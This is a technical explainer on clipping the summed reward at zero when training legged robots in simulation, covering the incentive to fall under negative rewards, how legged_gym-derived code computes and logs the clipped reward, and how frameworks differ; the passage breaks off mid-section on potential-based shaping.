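# Clipping the total reward at zero in legged-robot training, and how it changes the objective

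## Weighted-sum rewards for walking robots and the incentive to fall

Legged robots that learn to walk usually do so in simulation first, by trial and error, using a score that the training program computes many times a second. The score is a weighted sum of rewards for keeping to the commanded velocity and penalties for high torques, jerky joint motion and a bouncing body. Many training programs replace any negative total with zero, because a robot that collects mostly penalties could otherwise improve its score by falling over at once, which ends the attempt and stops the penalties. This removes the incentive to fall, but it also changes which behaviour scores best.

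### Reinforcement learning in brief

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, describes reinforcement learning as the study of agents and how they learn by trial and error. At each time step the agent, here the robot's control software, receives measurements of the robot and its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions, and in the work discussed here it is a neural network. Training changes the network to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, or one attempt from a starting pose to a reset.

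Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Murphy notes that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

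An episode ends in termination when the robot fails, typically because its body has touched the ground, and the robot receives no further reward. In Murphy's formal version, the robot enters a state that leads only back to itself, with zero reward each time. An episode can also end in a time-out when it reaches its maximum length, which is a convenience of the simulation and doesn't mean the robot failed.

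The return depends on future rewards, so most methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it from the current state. The learner then makes an action more likely if what followed was better than the critic predicted. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a widely used algorithm of this type. It limits each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, which is unrelated to clipping the reward.

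Time-outs need special handling because the robot would have kept earning rewards if the episode had continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) replaces those missing rewards with the critic's prediction of them, which practitioners call bootstrapping. Current work still separates time-outs from failures. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), an episode that reaches its fixed length is a time-out and bootstraps from the final state, while a contact of more than 1 newton on the torso resets the episode as a failure.

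### Nine terms in one sum

The clipping option spread with the training setup from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues' *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles, simulating 4,096 copies of it at once on a single graphics processor. This produced a usable policy in under 20 minutes, whereas earlier systems that also sensed the terrain had taken 82 hours or more.

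Each simulated robot received a random velocity and heading command and kept it for the whole episode. The policy set target joint positions 50 times a second. A robot started a new episode when its base touched the ground or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). PPO updated the policy after every 24 steps per robot, about half a second of simulated walking, so the critic had to estimate the rewards beyond that point. Bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent.

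The reward was a weighted sum of nine reward terms, each of them one measured quantity multiplied by a weight:

| Reward term | Measured quantity | Weight | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | φ(commanded minus actual horizontal velocity) | 1 | + |
| Angular velocity tracking | φ(commanded minus actual turning rate) | 0.5 | + |
| Feet air time | time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s, summed over the feet | 2 | + or − |
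| Linear velocity penalty | squared vertical velocity of the body | 4 | − |
| Angular velocity penalty | squared roll and pitch rates | 0.05 | − |
| Joint motion | squared joint accelerations plus squared joint velocities | 0.001 | − |
| Joint torques | squared torques | 0.00002 | − |
| Action rate | squared rate of change of the joint targets | 0.25 | − |
| Collisions | number of knee, shank or foot collisions | 0.001 | − |

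Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, so that the reward summed over one second does not depend on the step length.

The tracking kernel φ(error) = exp(−error²/0.25) turns an error into a score between 0 and 1. A robot that matches its command exactly scores 1. An error of 0.25 metres per second lowers the score to 0.78, an error of 0.5 to 0.37, and an error of 1 to 0.02. Above an error of 1 the kernel is almost flat, so the robot scores close to 0 however large the error is.

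The nine terms can be grouped into two numbers per time step. The task reward, P, is the sum of the positive terms, mainly the two tracking terms. The penalty total, C, is the size of the sum of the negative terms. The air-time term counts toward P when the feet swing for longer than half a second and toward C when they swing for less time. The raw sum is S = P − C.

Tracking can add at most 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 to P per step, but C has no upper limit because most of the penalties are squares. For example, a body moving up or down at 0.61 metres per second incurs a vertical-velocity penalty of 4 × 0.61², or about 1.5 before scaling by 0.02, which is enough to cancel the reward for perfect tracking.

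Later reward functions include more penalties. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking policies for robots of many shapes, uses two tracking terms, two rewards for being alive and nineteen penalties.

### Why a negative sum rewards falling

Suppose the raw sum is −0.5 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value Rudin and colleagues used. A robot that walks forever has a return of −0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.5/0.01 = −50. A robot that falls after one step receives −0.5 and then nothing, so its return is −0.5, one hundredth of the penalty for walking forever.

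In between, a robot that stays up for n steps has a return of −50 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). The same formula with the sign reversed covers a robot that earns +0.5 per step:

| Steps before the fall | Time at 50 steps per second | Return at −0.5 per step | Return at +0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 s | −4.8 | +4.8 |
| 50 | 1 s | −19.7 | +19.7 |
| 250 | 5 s | −45.9 | +45.9 |
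| never falls | – | −50 | +50 |

The comparison depends on the sign of the per-step reward, not its size. At −0.005 per step, the two extremes would be −0.5 and −0.005, and the learner would face the same choice. The table also shows that when the sum is negative, falling even one step sooner improves the total, so a learner that works by small adjustments can keep improving until the robot falls immediately.

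If the program bootstraps at time-outs, the robot can avoid future penalties only through a termination, which sets the value of the future to zero. At a time-out, the critic's prediction replaces the penalties that would have followed, so a predicted return of −50 still counts as −50.

The incentive to end an episode early when rewards are negative also arises outside legged locomotion. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a task with three states, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and end the episode at once if every reward is −1. Designers of goal-reaching tasks use this incentive deliberately. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, gave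 robot arms −1 per step until they reached a target, and the resulting policies got there about two to three times as fast as those trained on more elaborate rewards. The arms ended the penalties by reaching the target, but a walking robot can end them fastest by falling.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, demonstrated the effect in a system simple enough to plot in full. Their controller balanced a pendulum by applying a torque equal to θ times the angle of lean. The best value of θ was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright. When they scored the controller only with penalties and ended an episode whenever the lean passed 2 radians, a second, false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5. This setting drives the pendulum over so that the penalties stop. Hämäläinen and colleagues thought earlier literature had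 underemphasized the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings, and they singled out rewards that mix positive and negative terms in poor balance. The nine-term sum mixes its terms in this way.

Learning algorithms do respond to this incentive. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), none of the tested algorithms learned the best policy for a pendulum task when rewards were negative and failure counted as zero; they repeated the same failure. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) studied simulated walkers and varied the survival bonus, a constant reward for each time step on which the walker has not fallen. The walkers fell forward when the bonus was too small, and balanced without ever taking a step when it was too large.

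Designers have good reason to end episodes at a fall, even though letting them continue would keep the penalties accumulating while the robot lay on the ground. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to imitate recorded movements, reports that without early termination, the first stretch of training fills up with characters struggling on the ground, and the network spends much of its capacity on useless states. In the pendulum experiment, termination also removed a false optimum in which the pendulum hangs down to save effort. Designers keep the penalties too, because robots trained without them move in ways that hardware would not survive for long.

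### Why the problem comes early in training

A policy with random initial weights sends the joints more or less random targets. The robot misses its commanded velocity by a wide margin, so the kernel pays almost nothing, and it thrashes, so the squared penalties are large. The figures below apply five of the nine terms, at the weights in the paper, to two invented but plausible moments, before multiplication by the time step:

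| | Untrained robot | Competent walker |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity error | 1 m/s: +0.018 | 0.1 m/s: +0.961 |
| Turning-rate error | 1 rad/s: +0.009 | 0.1 rad/s: +0.480 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.5 m/s: −1.000 | 0.1 m/s: −0.040 |
| Roll and pitch rate | 2 rad/s: −0.200 | 0.3 rad/s: −0.005 |
| Torque at each of 12 joints | 40 N·m: −0.384 | 20 N·m: −0.096 |
| Sum | −1.557 | +1.300 |

Per step, the total is −0.031 for the untrained robot and +0.026 for the walker. Both totals would be lower if the example included the penalty for joint motion. At the weight printed in the paper, accelerations of 10 radians per second squared at all twelve joints would subtract another 1.2 before the conversion to per-step values, nearly all of the walker's surplus. A robot could therefore walk without moving chaotically and still have a negative total.

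The reward from walking well later can outweigh a bad start only if the policy recovers from that start. A robot that loses 0.5 per step while it finds its balance and then earns 0.5 per step forever has a positive return if the bad stretch lasts fewer than 69 steps, or just under 1.4 seconds. An untrained policy doesn't recover. The critic predicts the return of the current policy, so it predicts that the robot will keep thrashing and losing reward. Falling sooner improves the return, and the learner can find that improvement immediately because the robot is already falling over. Learning to walk takes many updates, and most of the intermediate policies still score below zero.

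A robot that falls immediately also collects no data on other behaviors, so once the policy has settled on falling, it has little chance to learn the value of a steady gait.

Heavy penalties can also make a robot stand still instead of walking. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its elaborate penalties could have this effect, teaching the robot to ignore the velocity reward. Standing still scores higher than falling if the raw reward sum is positive when the robot is motionless. If the sum is negative even at rest, falling scores higher than standing or walking.

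Rudin and colleagues released their training code under the name legged_gym. Its remedy, which the paper does not mention, fits in one line:

clipped reward = max(S, 0)

The LeggedGym-Ex documentation page *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows clipping the total reward at zero as an optional last step, after the weighted terms are added. A time step whose sum is negative then receives a reward of zero. *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback* (2022) explains that, for a humanoid whose reward is also never negative, ending an episode early can only lower the reward summed over the episode, so the network learns to avoid it. A robot that falls can still tie with one that stays up if the weighted sum is negative at every time step, because both then receive zero.

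## How the training code computes the clipped reward

The training program runs a short routine at every time step to compute the clipped reward. The routine keeps a separate total for each simulated robot, so the clip applies to each robot's total at that step, not to an average or to the total for an episode. Projects that build on legged_gym have kept this routine almost unchanged, and the documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a current descendant, includes most of it.

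### One reward computation, step by step

With simplified names, the routine looks like this:

```
raw_sum = 0
for each reward term:
    value = measured quantity × weight × time step
    raw_sum = raw_sum + value
    episode_log[term] = episode_log[term] + value

reward = raw_sum
if only_positive_rewards is on:
    reward = max(reward, 0)

if the episode ends in a fall:
    reward = reward + termination weight × time step
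```

The weights come from a configuration file. To add a term, a designer writes a function for the measured quantity and enters a weight under the same name in the file. When training starts, the program discards every term with a weight of zero and multiplies the rest by the time step. The time step is usually 0.02 seconds, because the simulator advances in steps of 0.005 seconds and the policy acts on every fourth one. In the newer library mjlab, this scaling is on by default but can be turned off, according to mujocolab.

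This multiplication doesn't change which steps are clipped, because a sum that is negative before it is also negative after it.

The only_positive_rewards setting controls the clip. It is on by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* and in the base configuration of CASSI, a project built on legged_gym that taught the four-legged robot Solo 8 gaits from recorded motions. According to a comment beside the setting in uithub's copy of CASSI's code, clipping "avoids early termination problems", meaning the incentive to fall.

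LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, a reference page for the class that contains the routine, lists the termination penalty as a separate, final step after the clip. The reward at a fall can therefore be negative even when only_positive_rewards is on.

If the program added the termination penalty before the clip, the clip would remove most of it. Suppose a robot has a raw sum of 0.01 on the step where it falls, and the penalty is 0.2. Adding the penalty after the clip gives a reward of 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19. Adding it before the clip gives max(0.01 − 0.2, 0) = 0, so the penalty lowers the reward by only 0.01. A falling robot's raw sum is often already negative, and then a penalty added before the clip would not change the reward at all.

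The program also multiplies the termination weight by the time step, so the penalty is smaller than it looks in the configuration file. LeggedGym-Ex gives a termination weight of zero in its example, while its guide to reward functions suggests values between −1 and −10. Multiplied by a time step of 0.02, these become −0.02 and −0.2. A termination weight of −1 therefore subtracts less than the 0.03 that a single step of perfect tracking can add. In CASSI's base configuration the weight is zero, so the program discards the term and the clip is the only protection against the incentive to fall.

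At a time-out, CASSI's PPO code adds the critic's prediction to the reward after this routine finishes, so the clip does not apply to that prediction.

### Why the logged terms do not add up to the trained reward

The routine records each reward term inside the loop, before it clips the total, so the log contains the full penalties from every step, including steps on which the learner received zero reward.

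Take a robot that alternates between the two moments worked out earlier, the untrained robot with a raw sum of −0.031 and the competent walker with +0.026. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, half of them of each kind, the totals are:

| | Raw sum | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps at +0.026 | +13.0 | +13.0 |
| 500 steps at −0.031 | −15.5 | 0 |
| Whole episode | −2.5 | +13.0 |

The logged terms add up to the raw total, which is negative, but the learner trains on the clipped total, which is positive. A designer who reads only the logged terms would wrongly conclude that this robot gets more reward by falling than by staying up.

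The two kinds of log also use different units. CASSI's code divides each term's episode total by the maximum episode length of 20 seconds before logging it, but reports the mean reward as a plain total per episode. In the example, the logged terms would add up to −2.5/20 = −0.125, next to a mean reward of 13. The code divides by 20 seconds even when an episode ends early, so a low value for the velocity-tracking term can mean poor tracking or short episodes. If a robot tracks its velocity command perfectly for 2 seconds and then falls, the logged value for that term is 0.1, compared with 1.0 if it tracks perfectly for the full 20 seconds.

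Once the units match, the gap between the two logs measures how much the clip removed. Since max(S, 0) = S + max(−S, 0), the following holds for any set of episodes without termination penalties:

mean reward − 20 × (sum of logged terms) = amount removed by the clip per episode

In the example, the total of the negative steps is 13 − 20 × (−0.125) = 15.5. In practice this is only an estimate, because the program averages the two logs differently. It averages the terms first over the robots that reset at the same moment and then over those moments, but it computes the mean reward by averaging individual episodes.

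A debugging function in LeggedGym-Ex's guide produces a similar mismatch. It prints the average of each measured quantity before weighting, then a total computed from the clipped reward. The averages don't add up to that total even when no step's reward falls below zero, because they are unweighted.

### Logging the clipped share

The average amount the clip adds back does not show how often it acts. That average is 0.003 per step if 10 per cent of steps have a raw sum of −0.03, and also if 60 per cent have a raw sum of −0.005. The gap between the logs is the same in both cases, although in the second case most of the penalties in the log had no effect on the reward.

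A designer can measure the clipped share directly with two lines placed between the loop and the clip:

```
log("clipped share",  average over robots of (raw_sum < 0))
log("clipped amount", average over robots of max(−raw_sum, 0))
```

With the settings from Rudin and colleagues, 4,096 robots and 24 time steps per update, the share of clipped steps in each update would be an average over 98,304 steps, enough to make sampling noise negligible. The designer can also split this share by terrain or commanded speed. An overall share of 10 per cent could come from a robot whose reward is clipped on most time steps on stairs and on almost none on flat ground.

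The clipped share should be an average over time steps. The program divides the per-term totals by the maximum episode length. If it stored the count of clipped steps with them and divided it the same way, episodes that end in an early fall would seem to have a small clipped share, even though they are the most likely to have a large one.

The code should also reuse the raw sum the routine has already computed instead of calling the reward functions again. The feet-air-time function advances each foot's timer every time it runs, so a second call in the same step would count the same 0.02 seconds twice and change the reward.

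Some programs let users recover the raw sum without changing the reward code. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, which reimplements the task for the four-legged A1 robot, stores each term's weighted value in a dictionary before it clips the total. Adding up the stored values for a step gives the raw sum, and a negative sum means the reward for that step was clipped to zero.

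### The paper and the released code state different objectives

The paper presents the total reward as a plain sum of nine terms. The README for the project's code, Robotic Systems Lab's *legged_gym*, also describes a plain sum. It explains that each non-zero weight adds a function to a list, and that the program sums the list to get the total reward. Neither document mentions that the program may then replace a negative sum with zero.

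The two versions ask the learner to maximise different quantities:

- the paper: the expected total of γᵗ × S
- the code with the clip on: the expected total of γᵗ × max(S, 0)

The clipped and unclipped objectives are equal for a policy whose raw reward sum never falls below zero. For any other policy, the clipped objective is larger, by an amount that depends on how often and how far the raw sum falls below zero. A policy can therefore rank above another under one objective and below it under the other.

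Someone who reimplements the reward from the paper alone also brings back the incentive to fall, and the paper doesn't explain how to remove it. Comparing that version's returns with those of the released code would mean little, even if both used the same weights. Rudin and colleagues don't state whether the clip was on when they trained the policies in the paper. The programmers of MushroomRL evidently worked from the code, because they describe their A1 task as resembling the environment from the paper and clip the total reward at zero.

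### The A1 weights

MushroomRL's version has ten terms. The table compares its weights with those in the paper, which are for the larger ANYmal, and with those in the base configuration that CASSI took from legged_gym. Penalties have a minus sign.

| Measured quantity | Paper, ANYmal | CASSI base configuration | MushroomRL, A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
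| Feet air time | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 |
| Joint velocities, squared | −0.001 | 0 | none |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.0002 |
| Action rate, squared | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Collisions | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Joint positions near their limits | none | none | −10 |

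The A1 list differs from the base configuration in only two places. It penalises torque 20 times as heavily, possibly because the A1 is a much lighter robot whose motors produce smaller torques. It also penalises any joint that leaves the middle 90 per cent of its range, in proportion to how far outside it goes.

The differences from the paper are much larger. The weight on collisions is 1,000 times as high in the code, and the weight on joint accelerations is 4,000 times lower. The difference in the acceleration weight may come partly from units. NVIDIA's AnymalTerrain, a closely related training task, squares the change in joint velocity from one step to the next without dividing it by the time step. An acceleration of 10 radians per second squared changes the velocity by 0.2 radians per second over one step, so the square is 0.04 instead of 100. If the paper's weight of 0.001 applies to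 the squared velocity change, it is equivalent to a weight of 0.0000004 on the squared acceleration, close to the 0.00000025 in the code.

With the weight in the code, the competent walker in the earlier example would lose 0.0003 instead of 1.2 for its joint accelerations, before multiplication by the time step.

The action-rate weights have the same problem. The paper's table lists a rate of change in the joint targets, but MushroomRL squares the difference between consecutive policy outputs before scaling them into joint angles, and doesn't divide by time. The weights of 0.25 and 0.01 therefore don't show which version penalises jerky commands more. To reproduce a published reward, a designer needs each term's function as well as its weight.

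### Which frameworks clip

AnymalTerrain has no setting to turn off the clip. In the copy included in the robot-learning library Rofunc, the code adds thirteen reward terms and clips the total at zero. It then adds the termination penalty, except at time-outs, and logs the thirteen unclipped terms. The log omits the termination penalty, so a designer who compares the logged terms with the reward used in training has to account for both the clip and the penalty.

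The clip is also used beyond the robots and simulators for which ETH Zurich and NVIDIA wrote it. MushroomRL applies it to an A1 task in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's successor to the simulator behind legged_gym, and has no setting to turn it off either. CASSI kept the clip for a reward that includes learned terms, which score how closely the robot's motion resembles the recordings and how easily a classifier can tell its gaits apart. These terms are added to the same sum as the penalties, so heavy penalties can push the total below zero and leave the robot with no imitation reward for that step.

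LeggedGym-Ex uses one base class for the four-legged Go2, the humanoids G1 and K1, and the two-legged TRON1. The clip is therefore on by default for humanoids, as it is for ANYmal, although an individual robot's settings can turn it off. Some other descendants offer an exponential formula in place of the clip.

The reward manager in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current framework for robot learning, adds the weighted terms without clipping the sum, so negative totals reach the learner. Designers can discourage falling with a termination penalty instead. A function in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* counts how many of the chosen failure conditions occurred on a step, so the penalty doubles if two occur together. The function returns zero at a time-out.

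These penalties can be far larger than the ones LeggedGym-Ex suggests. For the humanoid H1, the weight is −200, according to Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, a set of Korean study notes on Isaac Lab's settings. With a time step of 0.02 seconds, a fall subtracts 4 from the reward, which is about the total reward for 133 steps of perfect tracking at the weights in Rudin and colleagues' paper.

| Code | Robots | Clip at zero | Termination penalty |
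|---|---|---|---|
| AnymalTerrain, in Rofunc's copy | ANYmal | always | added after the clip |
| CASSI | Solo 8 | on by default | weight of zero in the base configuration |
| LeggedGym-Ex | Go2, G1, K1, TRON1 | on by default | optional, added after the clip |
| MushroomRL | A1 | always | none |
| Isaac Lab | H1 and others | none in the reward manager | an ordinary term in the sum; −200 for H1 |

The difference affects anyone who moves a project between frameworks. The Robotic Systems Lab reports in its README that it has moved the legged_gym environments to Orbit, the forerunner of Isaac Lab, and encourages users to follow. A designer who copies legged_gym weights into Isaac Lab changes the objective even if every weight and measured quantity stays the same. Steps whose total reward was clipped to zero now have a negative reward, and if the copied termination weight is also zero, nothing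 offsets the incentive to fall.

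## The objective that clipping produces

With the clip on, the learner maximises the discounted total of max(S, 0). Splitting the raw sum into task reward and penalty total, S = P − C, gives an identity that makes the effect of the clip easier to read:

max(0, P − C) = P − min(P, C)

If C is smaller than P, the raw sum is positive, so clipping doesn't change it and both sides equal P − C. If C is at least P, the left side is zero and the right side is P − P, which is also zero.

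On the right-hand side, the robot earns its task reward and then loses whichever is smaller, P or C. A step's penalties can therefore cost at most that step's task reward:

| Task reward P | Penalty total C | Raw sum | Clipped reward | Cost of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

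The first and last rows have the same penalty total, but it lowers the reward by 0.4 when the robot is tracking its command well and by 0.1 when it is not. In a plain weighted sum, it would lower the reward by 0.4 in both cases.

When the total reward is above zero, one more unit of task reward raises the clipped reward by one unit, and one more unit of penalty lowers it by one. When the total is below zero, small changes in either have no effect. In the last row, better tracking doesn't raise the clipped reward until P exceeds 0.4, and gentler motion doesn't raise it until C drops below 0.1.

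The return over an episode is the discounted sum of P minus the discounted sum of min(P, C). The cap applies to each step separately, so a very large total penalty on one step cannot reduce the reward from any other step.

### No state has a negative value

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this definition. A terminal state pays no further reward, so its value is exactly zero. With the clip on, and no termination penalty, the value of every other state is at least zero:

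1. The clipped reward at each step is zero or more.
2. The discount factor is positive, so every discounted reward is also zero or more, and so is their sum.
3. The value is an average of such sums over everything that might happen, so it can't be negative either.

Ending the episode yields zero reward from then on, and continuing yields at least zero, so ending is never better. Continuing is strictly better if the policy has any chance of later reaching a step where the raw reward sum is positive.

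This result compares stopping with continuing after the same history, so a policy that falls can still score higher than a different policy that stays up. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that lunges at exactly the commanded velocity, earns 0.03 per step and falls after 20 steps has a return of 3 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 0.55. A robot that shuffles along forever for 0.005 per step has a return of 0.5. The lunge scores higher because it earns more before the fall, and it would score even higher if the robot didn't fall.

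The proof assumes only that the reward is never negative, so it also applies to rewards designed to stay nonnegative without clipping. For example, *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival signal of 0 or 1 by an energy-saving factor between 0 and 1.

If a termination penalty of size K is added after the clip, continuing is still never worse than falling now, because all the other rewards are zero or more and discounting shrinks the penalty for a later fall. A robot that falls now loses K, one that falls n steps later loses γⁿ × K, and one that never falls loses nothing. With K = 0.2, for example, postponing a fall by 50 steps reduces the discounted penalty from 0.2 to 0.12. Values can now be negative, but never below −K.

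Discounting favours postponing a penalty, even when the designer does not want the delay. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot received its main reward at the end of the episode and larger penalties while walking than while standing. It could raise its return by delaying the walk, so the designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. The same effect is useful when the penalty is for falling, because the robot raises its return by staying up longer.

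If a robot's total reward before clipping is negative at every step and there is no termination penalty, its return after clipping is zero whether it falls or stays up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to fall without creating one to stay up. Adding even a tiny termination penalty gives staying up a higher return than falling.

### How quickly the A1 penalties reach the cap

The weights in MushroomRL's A1 task determine how much motion it takes to reach the cap. Perfect tracking earns 1 for linear velocity and 0.5 for turning rate, so P = 1.5. All figures here exclude the multiplication by the 0.02-second time step.

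The collision term subtracts 1 for each leg segment in contact with something. It covers eight segments, the four thighs and the four calves. For a robot that is otherwise tracking perfectly:

| Segments in contact | Raw sum | Clipped reward | Cost of the latest contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −6.5 | 0 | 0 |

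Two simultaneous collisions carry a nominal penalty of 2.0, but the robot has only 1.5 of reward to lose, so together they reduce its reward by 1.5. A third collision doesn't reduce the reward any further, and neither do the remaining five.

The joint-limit term subtracts 10 per radian of excess, so a total excess of 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees, cancels the whole 1.5. The program adds up the excess over all twelve joints, so 0.0125 radians at each joint, less than one degree, is enough. A single joint can exceed the limit by 0.15 radians only if its full range is at least 3 radians, because the penalised margin at each end is 5 per cent of the range.

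The same calculation works for every penalty. The middle column below gives the amount of motion at which each penalty alone cancels perfect tracking. The last column gives the amount that cancels the task reward of a robot with a velocity error of 1 metre per second and a turning-rate error of 1 radian per second:

| Penalised quantity | Cancels P = 1.5 | Cancels P = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity | 0.87 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
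| Roll and pitch rate, combined | 5.5 rad/s | 0.74 rad/s |
| Torque, at each of 12 joints | 25 N·m | 3.4 N·m |
| Acceleration, at each of 12 joints | 707 rad/s² | 96 rad/s² |
| Change in joint target per step, at each of 12 joints | 0.88 rad | 0.12 rad |
| Joint angles past their limits, total | 0.15 rad | 0.003 rad |
| Leg segments in contact | 2 | 1 |

The tracking kernel gives 0.018 for an error of 1, so this robot's task reward is 0.018 × 1.5 = 0.027. A motionless robot earns this reward when commanded to walk forward at 1 metre per second and turn at 1 radian per second, the largest forward speed and turning rate in the A1 task.

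All the penalties together can then lower this robot's reward by at most 0.027, which is 1/55 of the most they can lower the reward of a robot that tracks perfectly. A single collision lowers the reward by 1.0 for the robot that tracks well, but by only 0.027 for the motionless one. Joint torques of 3.4 newton-metres are enough to bring the motionless robot to this limit, and the A1 controller applies that much torque to a joint at rest 0.17 radians, or about 10 degrees, from its target.

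The feet-air-time term, which applies only when a foot touches down, can raise the cap or reduce it to zero. If two feet land together after 0.7 seconds in the air, each is 0.2 seconds over the half-second threshold, so the term adds 0.4 to the task reward and the penalties can lower that step's total reward by up to 1.9. If all four feet land together after 0.1 seconds, the term is −1.6, which is enough to cancel the reward for perfect tracking on that step without any other penalty.

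### Rescaling the weights and adding a constant

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines positive linear scaling as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and constant shift as adding the same number to every reward. Scaling the total reward gives the same result whether it is done before or after clipping at zero, but the order can change the result of a constant shift.

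If a designer multiplies all the weights by a positive number c, the clipped reward becomes max(c × S, 0) = c × max(S, 0). This multiplies every return by c and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The designer has to multiply the termination weight too, or the penalty for falling will change relative to the other reward terms. Training may still turn out differently, because many PPO programs add a bonus for varied actions that does not scale with the reward.

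Clipping changes the reward more drastically than rescaling does. Skalse and colleagues define a broad class of changes that keep all rewards in the same order and map zero, and only zero, to zero. Positive linear scaling belongs to this class, but clipping does not, because it turns raw sums of −0.1 and −5 both into zero, and no later rescaling can separate them.

Adding a constant to the unclipped reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if every episode has the same length. If episodes can end early in a fall, a positive constant acts as a survival bonus. When the reward is clipped, the effect also depends on whether the designer adds the constant before or after the clip.

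*Shape Your Body* uses one of each. Its reward contains two constants for being alive, each with a weight of 0.05, one inside the clip and one outside:

reward = max(S + 0.05, 0) + 0.05

Here S stands for the tracking rewards and penalties without the constants. Each constant has a different effect:

| S | Clip only | Constant inside | Constant outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
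| −0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The constant inside the clip lowers the threshold for S from 0 to −0.05. Steps with S between −0.05 and 0 now get a positive reward, and their penalties affect it again. In the identity, the constant adds 0.05 to P, so penalties can reduce the reward by up to 0.05 more. When S is below −0.05, the reward is still zero and the constant has no effect.

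The constant outside the clip does not change the clipping threshold, and the robot receives it on every step, even when the rest of the reward is zero. With this constant, even a robot whose every step is below the floor gets a higher return by staying up than by falling. The constant is 0.001 per step after multiplication by the time step. At a discount factor of 0.99, it adds up to 0.1 for a robot that stays up forever and 0.001 for one that falls after a single step.

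In *Shape Your Body*, a single coefficient rises from 0 to 1 during training, increasing both constants and all the penalties from zero. At the start, the reward consists only of the tracking terms, which are never negative, so clipping has no effect.

### Very large penalty weights

If a designer multiplies only the penalties by a factor k, the clipped reward becomes max(P − k × C, 0). With P = 1.5 and C = 0.1, it is 1.4 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 10, and zero at k = 15 or more. As k grows without limit, the reward approaches P on steps with no penalty and zero on all others.

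This limit is useful only for penalties that are exactly zero during acceptable motion, such as those for collisions or joint limits. With a large weight on such a penalty, the robot receives its task reward only on steps where the penalty is zero. A torque penalty never reaches zero in practice, because a robot needs torque to stand. If its weight becomes large enough, the total is negative on every step, and clipping gives the robot zero reward whether it stands or falls.

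Some penalties reach the limit at ordinary weights. If the A1 can earn at most 1.5 from tracking, a collision weight of 1.5 already removes the whole reward from a step with one contact. Raising the weight to 15 or 1,500 has no further effect, except on steps where a long swing has raised P above 1.5.

Without the clip, a collision weight of 1,500 would give a step with one contact a reward of about −1,500. The robot would do almost anything to avoid collisions, and could avoid them by falling. With the clip, a collision reduces the reward for that step by at most the task reward, or 0.03 after multiplication by the time step, so even a larger weight can't enforce a strict ban on collisions. The robot would still gain by knocking a shin against the edge of a stair if that increased its later rewards by more than 0.03.

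### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add shaping terms, extra rewards that guide a robot toward useful states before it has learned the task. These terms can change which behaviour is best. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress toward a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the rewards repeatedly.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a score, such as how close the robot's body is to its normal height. At each step, the program adds the discounted change in that score:

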